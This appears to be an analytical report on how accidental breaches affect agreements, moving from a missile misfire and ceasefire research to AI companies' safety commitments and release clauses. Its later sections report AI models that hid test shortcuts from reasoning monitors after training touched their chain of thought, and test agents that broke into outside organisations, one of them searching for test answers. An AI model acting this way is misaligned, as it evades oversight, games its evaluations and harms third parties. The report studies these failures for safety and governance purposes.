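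In *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, Kimball (2022) contrasts the delay with a 2005 agreement under which each country gives at least 72 hours' notice of a ballistic missile test. Following that agreement would not have helped here, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and an accidental launch can't be announced in advance.

Pakistan's foreign ministry replied on 12 March with a list of questions, which the newspaper Dawn printed. It asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had failed, whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance, and why India had waited to acknowledge the incident until Pakistan announced it. The ministry also asked whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. It demanded a joint investigation, arguing that an Indian inquiry was not enough for a missile that had landed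 in Pakistan. Pakistan's national security adviser said it was "hard to believe anything this Indian government says".

India investigated alone. On 23 August its air force reported that three officers had departed from standard procedures and had been dismissed, according to Janes (2022). More details emerged when one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. The charges in LiveLaw's *Brahmos Missile Misfire* refer to a simulated exercise and a convoy of mobile launchers, not to maintenance. Sharma was charged with failing to ensure that the missiles' combat connectors were unplugged before the convoy moved. The air force told the court that the crew knew the connectors were still attached and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. Sharma says he was in no position to prevent the launch, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to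 Pakistan* (2024).

India's first explanation, a "technical malfunction", was therefore at least incomplete, though the launch does seem to have been unintended. It was also less embarrassing than saying that a crew had fired a live missile during an exercise. India may not have known more after two days, but a government that gives a cause before it has investigated risks having to change its story. It would have been safer to say that the launch was an accident and the cause was unknown. Later admissions were more convincing because they were embarrassing. In March 2023 a government lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

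Pakistan did not fire back during the two days when India was silent, before it had heard any of these explanations. To explain this restraint, Kimball points out that the missile carried no nuclear warhead, hit neither a military target nor civilians, and landed when relations between the two countries were relatively calm. A single missile falling on farmland also makes little sense as an attack. Pakistan could infer this for itself, much as the British might have done with the dozen bombers over London in 1940. It also had no obvious wish for a war that month.

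A hotline could hardly have helped during the flight. Pakistan had seven minutes from detecting the missile to its impact, and the Indian crew would first have had to report their mistake to somebody senior enough to call Islamabad. A hotline could have helped afterwards if the missile had killed soldiers, because Pakistan would have had to decide on a response during those two days without knowing whether more missiles were coming. Pakistan's foreign ministry warned that, given the short distances, a misreading by either side could lead to countermeasures with "grave consequences".

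### Shots at a Korean guard post

In September 2018, North and South Korea signed a military agreement that stopped exercises near their border, created no-fly zones and removed some of the guard posts in the demilitarised zone between them. On 3 May 2020, four North Korean machine-gun rounds hit a South Korean guard post. Nobody was hurt. South Korean troops fired back about half an hour later.

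South Korea's military quickly said the shots were probably not deliberate. It cited thick fog, a likely change of shift on the northern side and farmers working normally nearby. The UN Command, the American-led body that supervises the 1953 armistice, sent investigators to the southern side. It asked the North for information but got no formal answer. On 26 May it announced that both Koreas had broken the armistice, the North by firing and the South by firing back, but that it could not determine whether the North's shots were intentional.

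The South Korean defence ministry objected that the UN Command had reached its conclusion without properly investigating the North. Its irritation is understandable, because the finding treated the South's return fire the same as the original shots. But an observer that excuses every reply would encourage the exchanges it is supposed to prevent. The UN Command also had access to only one side, so it could establish who fired and when, but not why.

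The 2018 agreement survived mainly because the South Korean government wanted it to. President Moon Jae-in had negotiated it and did not want an escalation. The North's silence did not help him, but he had enough evidence of an accident not to pursue the matter further.

A series of quarrels over other things ended the agreement. In June 2020 North Korea cut its hotlines with the South in a dispute over propaganda leaflets. This shows how easily a government can switch off a crisis channel when relations are bad. After the North launched a spy satellite in November 2023, a new and more hawkish government in Seoul suspended the no-fly clause. The North then abandoned the whole agreement and began to rebuild its guard posts. In June 2024, after the North sent balloons carrying rubbish across the border, the South suspended what was left.

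### Evidence from ceasefires

These cases are too few to show whether commissions and observers generally help. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Page Fortna (2003) studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. She estimated how different measures changed the risk that war would resume, given that peace had lasted until then, and controlled for other influences on how long peace lasts, such as the countries' history of conflict and whether one side had won decisively.

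Peace tended to last longer after stronger agreements. The measures that seemed to help included demilitarised zones, joint commissions for resolving disputes, and peacekeepers, a category that includes unarmed monitors. A demilitarised zone works partly by keeping soldiers miles apart, so they are less likely to shoot at one another by mistake. It also gives the defender more time to respond, since an attacker has to cross the zone first.

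The sample of 48 ceasefires is small, and several involve the same rivals, such as Israel and its neighbours. The study also measures whether full-scale war resumed, so a ceasefire with shootings every week counts as a success if no war follows. The results therefore provide little direct evidence of how a commission handles a single breach.

*Introducing the Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer and much larger collection of 2,202 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020. But these are all from civil conflicts, and many are one-sided declarations. A rebel group may also have much less control over its fighters than a government has over its army.

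### Hard cases and missing records

Comparing ceasefires that have monitors with those that don't can be misleading, because governments and the UN don't send monitors at random. Suppose monitors halve the risk of failure everywhere, from 80% to 40% in hard cases and from 20% to 10% in easy ones. If most monitors go to the hard cases, monitored ceasefires could still fail more often than unmonitored ones.

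| | With monitors | Failures | Without monitors | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 80 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
| Easy cases | 20 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| All cases | 100 | 34 | 100 | 32 |

Monitored ceasefires fail slightly more often in this example, although the monitors are very effective. Fortna's controls are meant to correct for this, but they work only if a researcher can measure what makes a case hard. The opposite bias is also possible. Rivals who already want peace may find it easier to agree on a commission, which then gets credit for a peace that would have lasted without it. For example, Soviet and American admirals both wanted to avoid collisions before they had an agreement about them.

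Historical cases are also a biased sample, because accidents that lead nowhere leave fewer traces. Suppose 10 out of 100 accidents escalate. If historians hear about all 10 but only one in ten of the other 90, they will have 19 cases and find that more than half escalated, when the actual figure is 10%. The privacy of the Standing Consultative Commission made this bias worse. Details of its early successes became public only because the Senate was debating a new treaty, whereas Krasnoyarsk was widely known.

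A working commission can also make compliance look worse by giving people somewhere to report breaches. A rise in recorded incidents after a new agreement might therefore mean more violations or just better reporting. The reported fall in incidents at sea is more persuasive because the yearly review gave both navies an incentive to record every incident.

### Breaches staged by a third party

Breaches can also come from groups that are not party to the agreement. In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) study attacks by extremists, often called spoilers, who want an agreement to fail. They can succeed without defeating either side, by making one side stop trusting the other.

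In one model, a government is negotiating with moderates on the other side but doesn't know whether they are sincere. When extremists from that side attack, the government usually knows who did it, but has to work out whether the moderates tried and failed to prevent the attack or let it happen.

Extremist violence does the most damage to an agreement between a government and moderates when the moderates appear able to control it. If they could normally stop such attacks, one that gets through makes them look insincere, whereas the government learns little about their intentions if they are weak. Similarly, a rival known for tight control gets less benefit of the doubt after an accident.

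Kydd and Walter apply this to the Israeli-Palestinian peace process. Yasser Arafat looked strong after winning the Palestinian election of January 1996. When suicide bombers killed dozens of Israelis in February and March, many Israelis concluded that he could have stopped the attacks but chose not to. In May, voters narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, who was much more sceptical of the peace process than his opponent.

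A spoiler can do even more harm by disguising an attack as the rival's own work. The injured side then sees an apparently ordinary breach and cannot easily tell a sincere denial from a false one. When Pakistan asked about "rogue elements", it was trying to rule out something similar, a launch by people outside the Indian chain of command.

Investigators can thwart a disguised attack by tracing it to the people who carried it out, but they must do this before the injured side retaliates, and they need access to evidence on both sides of the border. In Korea, the UN Command had three weeks but no access to the North. Identifying the attackers doesn't establish whether the rival tolerated the attack, so the rival still has to show that it tried to stop them. Arresting the attackers despite opposition at home is better evidence of this than condemning the attack.

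## What have AI companies promised, and does a rival's breach release them?

AI companies have made most of their safety promises to governments or the public. If one company breaks such a promise, its rivals' promises still stand. The leading companies have not announced a system of mutual restraint among themselves. But some of their safety policies now allow a rival's conduct to release them from part of what they promised.

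### Promises to governments

Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government in July 2023, and eight more did so that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, with "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. Each company promised to publish thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking the promise.

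The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
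- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

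President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October a White House task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

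None of the four layers depends on what a rival does. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". One signatory's breach would therefore give the others no formal reason to drop their controls. Keeping the controls might not be hard either, since Deutscher writes that the companies had already adopted several of them.

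### The companies' own frameworks

Each company's own safety framework is more specific. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets safeguards for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability, for example in biology or hacking. Under it, company leaders can approve or reject the safety recommendations they receive, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach. It also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

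California's law makes some of these promises legally enforceable, which the Accord does not. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. But a developer that wants to relax a rule can often do so legally by publishing the revised framework and its reasons for the change.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

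Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and risk reports on its models. It aims to have outside experts review these reports. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic (2026) also describes small breaches of its own policy that it disclosed in October 2024. It had finished one set of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline and had left some standard techniques out of other tests. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal, extended the interval between tests to six months, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The three-day delay was trivial, and rushed tests may well be worse than late ones, but the company that broke the rule also decided how serious the breach was and what the new rule should be.

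The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also said that the company's adoption of the protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### Two release clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the risk has actually changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

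Anthropic's February 2026 revision sets a different condition for release. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes a promise to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A rival that caught up would therefore release Anthropic from the promise, even if that rival had followed every safety practice.

A significant lead gives a company a long response window. The clause therefore removes the promise to delay when that window is short, which is when every company is under the most pressure to cut precautions. Anthropic may still pause in that situation, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks fit.

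Neither clause distinguishes an accidental breach from a deliberate one. OpenAI's clause refers to a system that a rival "releases", which would probably exclude a model that escaped during testing or was stolen. It could include a model whose safeguards failed after launch because of a software error. The requirement to confirm that the risk has changed should rule out a fault that the rival repairs within hours, because it depends on the breach's effect, whether or not the rival intended it.

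OpenAI's clause requires more evidence than Anthropic's, which depends on what Anthropic believes about its own lead. But OpenAI's four conditions don't require it to restore the old safeguards once the rival has fixed the problem. Anthropic's conditional commitments may be easier to restore, because it says it will keep to the industry-wide recommendations when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". If that confidence returned after an accident, the commitment should presumably apply again without a new decision.

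OpenAI's charter contains an older promise that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A rival's lead would thus increase OpenAI's restraint, whereas it ends Anthropic's promise to delay. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or what counts as close, so OpenAI might never have to act on the promise.

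### Is a conditional promise worth less?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

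This argument is weak because every company can make it. If each believes it is more careful than its rivals, each will conclude that it should keep going. Two companies that each promise to hold back if the other does can keep their promises by holding back together or by racing together. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by resisting regulation. He thought it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

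People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people responsible for the new policy, says that earlier versions had always allowed for changes if other developers did not keep similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on LessWrong cited an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay a model if needed until protections were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

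If rivals and the public misunderstood the old promise, they may misjudge later conduct. Outsiders could mistake a company's use of an escape clause they hadn't noticed for a broken promise. Anthropic's new wording at least makes that mistake less likely.

### How one accident could loosen two companies' rules

Suppose companies A and B each block 95% of attempts to use their models for a serious attack. A software error then reduces A's rate to 60%. B, which has a release clause like OpenAI's, lowers its rate to 80% to speed up a launch. The last column assumes that an attacker makes one attempt on each company's model and the two attempts succeed or fail independently.

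| Stage | A blocks | B blocks | Attacker succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| A's safeguards fail | 60% | 95% | 43% |
| B relaxes its safeguards | 60% | 80% | 52% |
| A repairs the error | 95% | 80% | 24% |

B's relaxation adds more risk after A repairs its error than before. While A's failure lasts, the relaxation raises the risk from 43% to 52%, and B might argue that this is not a meaningful increase because A's failure had already created most of the risk. Once A repairs the error, B's relaxation is the only reason the risk is 24% instead of 10%, and the clause doesn't require B to reverse it.

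The condition that B must stay above A limits the damage. If every company had the same clause, none could use it to go below the level of the company it cited, so the clause alone could never weaken the industry's weakest safeguards. But every other company could lower its safeguards almost to that level.

A promise to delay that depends on a company's lead sets no such minimum. Suppose a third company, C, has a condition like Anthropic's. B launches sooner because it relaxed its safeguards, then uses the revenue to buy more computing power and catches up with C. C no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it stops delaying its models. A's breach was an accident, and B and C followed their policies, but all three may now be taking more risk than they wanted to.

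A could have avoided this by hiding its error. Release clauses that treat a reported accident like a deliberate breach therefore give companies a reason to stay quiet, as a large fixed penalty for an apology would. A company can also hide a deliberately skipped internal safeguard more easily than a public failure, so rivals may respond more often to accidents than to cheating.

### What a joint pause would need

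Anthropic came closest to proposing a mutual restraint regime in June 2026. In an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic wanted several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. It argued that a unilateral pause would only change which company was in front.

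Anthropic added that a credible pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These terms would determine what happened after an accident. Without an agreed trigger, each company could decide for itself whether a rival's failure was serious enough to require a pause. If the terms for lifting the pause were missing, the company with the most to gain from resuming would have a reason to declare the danger over. An adjudicator would need access inside the companies to tell whether a violation was deliberate. Anthropic acknowledged that no existing institution has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous.

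Felstead describes a more detailed scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In this scheme, a faulty test at one company could stop all of them. If five companies each test four models a year, and each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistaken pause in a year is about 64%. Requiring a model to fail a second, independent test before a pause would reduce this to about 5%. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring two failures would catch only 81%.

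Companies would also have to believe that the others preferred a joint pause to racing. Anthropic's statement describes the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, who would rather cooperate as long as the others do. Felstead thinks participants would have huge incentives to break a pause and gain market power, which would make it a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, but no company did. That is consistent with either game, since none could be confident that the others would pause.

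### Could the companies legally agree to stop?

A joint pause would look much like the cartels discussed earlier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they usually rule agreements to limit output illegal without considering the justification.

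Felstead argues that for a pause to work, companies would need to make commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defectors, and that these same features would prove an illegal agreement. A purely unilateral pause raises little concern because it involves no agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still suppress another's output.

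A safety justification might not help in court. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that they face a different kind of risk, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might accept this argument for pauses that depend on tests and are monitored. But a company that relied on the argument could face years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from states even if federal officials approved.

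Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It could also amend the law that protects joint research, which excludes agreements to restrict output. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue new guidance more quickly. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC in March 2026 and had opposed withdrawing its earlier guidance, is now a vice chair of the White House task force on AI. His role there may make federal prosecution of safety cooperation less likely, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

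There is also a good case against a broad exemption. A few companies already dominate parts of the AI industry, and an agreement to stop for safety could protect them from smaller competitors. Felstead therefore wants a narrow exemption with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, and that collective safety outweighed the need for an antitrust exemption. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) also describes a proposed exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would help companies exchange evidence about some incidents but would not cover an agreement to pause.

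For now, the law favours tacit restraint, in which each company announces its own policy and watches what the others do. This avoids the legal risk of an agreement but leaves the companies without a shared procedure for deciding whether a breach was an accident.

### Parallel restraint on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI showed similar restraint in December 2026 after finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data and communications. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

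It isn't clear that either company's restraint depends on the other's. Even if its rival were careless, each would have good reasons to keep a dangerous finding secret, including preserving its relationship with the government and avoiding harm to its own customers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside a few companies.

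If one company accidentally revealed an attack, a second company would gain little by continuing to hide it, even if the first apologized. But the second company would still have reason to keep its other findings secret, so the two could treat each weakness separately instead of letting one leak end their restraint on all of them.

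## What happened after AI companies' own accidents?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each disclosed that they accidentally let a model's written reasoning influence its training. The companies try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that models being tested broke into other organisations' computers. No company's leaders ordered or wanted these incidents, so they were accidental violations of safety practices that several rivals share. These incidents are early evidence of whether one AI company's accident leads others to drop their precautions.

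### Why companies avoid grading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act or answer. During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader sees only the result, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. A model that is about to cheat often states its plan plainly, and a second program can read the plan and flag it. If the grader also scores the reasoning, training favours attempts in which the model cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI found that when the reasoning is strongly supervised in this way, models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

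*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, explains when this monitoring should work. On hard tasks, models have to write their reasoning down because they use the text as working memory. On easier tasks they only tend to do so, and training can remove that tendency. The paper recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing the model. It doesn't recommend banning training that affects the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues thought a small loss of monitorability might be worth a large gain in safety, and warned that firm commitments could rule out useful methods.

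A company that grades its models' reasoning mainly weakens its own ability to spot misbehavior by reading that reasoning, so a rival has little reason to copy the mistake. That could change if giving up readable reasoning made models better or cheaper. Developers may want shorter reasoning, and some researchers are building models that reason without words at all. If one company gained a lead that way, its rivals would be under pressure to follow, whether or not it had started by accident.

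### Mistakes at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's reasoning as well, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

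*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words about cheating in its reasoning became 61% rarer. If those signs are a fair measure, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at first and 80 later, so unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46. Anyone relying on the reasoning would have thought cheating was falling when it was rising.

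Google did not use this small run for any product. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the grading process in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had affected a much smaller part of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood, a research group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, learned of these errors from Anthropic's publications.

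Redwood thought Anthropic could have caught the larger error in a few hours by checking 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8% of samples were faulty, there would be about a 1 in 4,000 chance that all 100 looked fine. But the smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the grading. OpenAI later ran an automatic scan of its past training runs and disclosed that it had made the mistake too. The error affected 1.5% of attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm, partly because seeing the reasoning didn't measurably change the graders'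 scores. This doesn't contradict Google's result, since Google penalized shortcuts directly.

OpenAI had asked Redwood to review a draft of its findings. The reviewer mostly agreed with them and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. He put the chance that the training had taught the models not to mention dangerous goals at perhaps 3%. He also noted that OpenAI had not published the scale of its training, which is commercially sensitive, and that its case would not convince a reader who distrusted the company.

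None of the three companies has publicly relaxed the practice because a rival broke it. In August, OpenAI began to rely more heavily on monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning. Google cited its own accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if a company quietly relaxed the practice, though, given that Anthropic and OpenAI missed their own mistakes for so long.

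The practice could also lose its value without anyone breaking it. Redwood points out that grading only a model's final answers can still change how it reasons. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and proposes training models to keep their written reasoning informative. If companies adopt this, the rule might change from leaving the reasoning alone to training it only in approved ways. Rivals would find that harder to check, just as "some gas" is harder to check than "no gas".

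### Models that broke into other organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including a research model it never intended to release. On 9 July an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test, and obtained some private data. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone outside the test.

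Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The next day the company linked the attack to its agents, and on 21 July it disclosed this publicly (OpenAI (2026)). For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI, like the German government after the sinking of the *Athenia*, did not know that its own side was responsible. Unlike the German government, it admitted responsibility within a day of finding out.

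OpenAI had missed earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI also had programs that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It calculated that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The mistakes in training also matter for containment, because a model that has learned to keep quiet about its plans would be harder to catch this way.

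The disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious one, a model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

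Anthropic's confession is better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's, because Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI risked exposure, since Hugging Face had already announced an attack and reported it to the police. But confessing was also less damaging for Anthropic once OpenAI had gone first, and Anthropic used the occasion to distinguish its case from OpenAI's. It called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment problem, because it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Even so, one model recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Meta also revealed that a model had accessed real organisations during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

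Anthropic's cases began as technical accidents, in the terms used for wartime accidents, while OpenAI's was closer to an unauthorised act. OpenAI published a passage in which an agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", while other agents refused to take part. OpenAI responded by restricting access to the research model and encrypting it.

### From the first pause to the planned investigations

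OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research that involved running code or tools with internet access, then restarted projects one by one. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said then, and again in its incident report eight days later, that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

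OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause both to the accident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. OpenAI might have slowed down for Astra even if no agent had touched Hugging Face.

OpenAI also changed how it handles alarms that may be false. If its monitors raise a highest-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This will sometimes stop harmless work, but only OpenAI's own. If rivals shared this rule, one company's faulty monitor could interrupt everyone else's research.

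On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They said competition made it hard for any company or country to do so alone.

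The many signatories held different views. In comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

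The break-in at Hugging Face probably added to the letter's support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But the letter was about AI systems that design their successors, and in June Anthropic had already raised the idea of a joint pause.

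On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside each company. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.

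The accidents were only part of the background to these statements. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) connects the statements to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Congressional elections were also seven weeks away, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

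The Trump administration was unenthusiastic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week, "We can't pause," because China would not. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they wanted regulation that favoured them or were trying to influence the election. Amodei had accepted part of the objection about China, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones allowed.

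Parts of the industry also resisted. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the Wall Street Journal that it was dangerous to think only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. Musk's company was suing over California's AI transparency rules that summer, a few weeks before he wrote that "Dario is right". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits.

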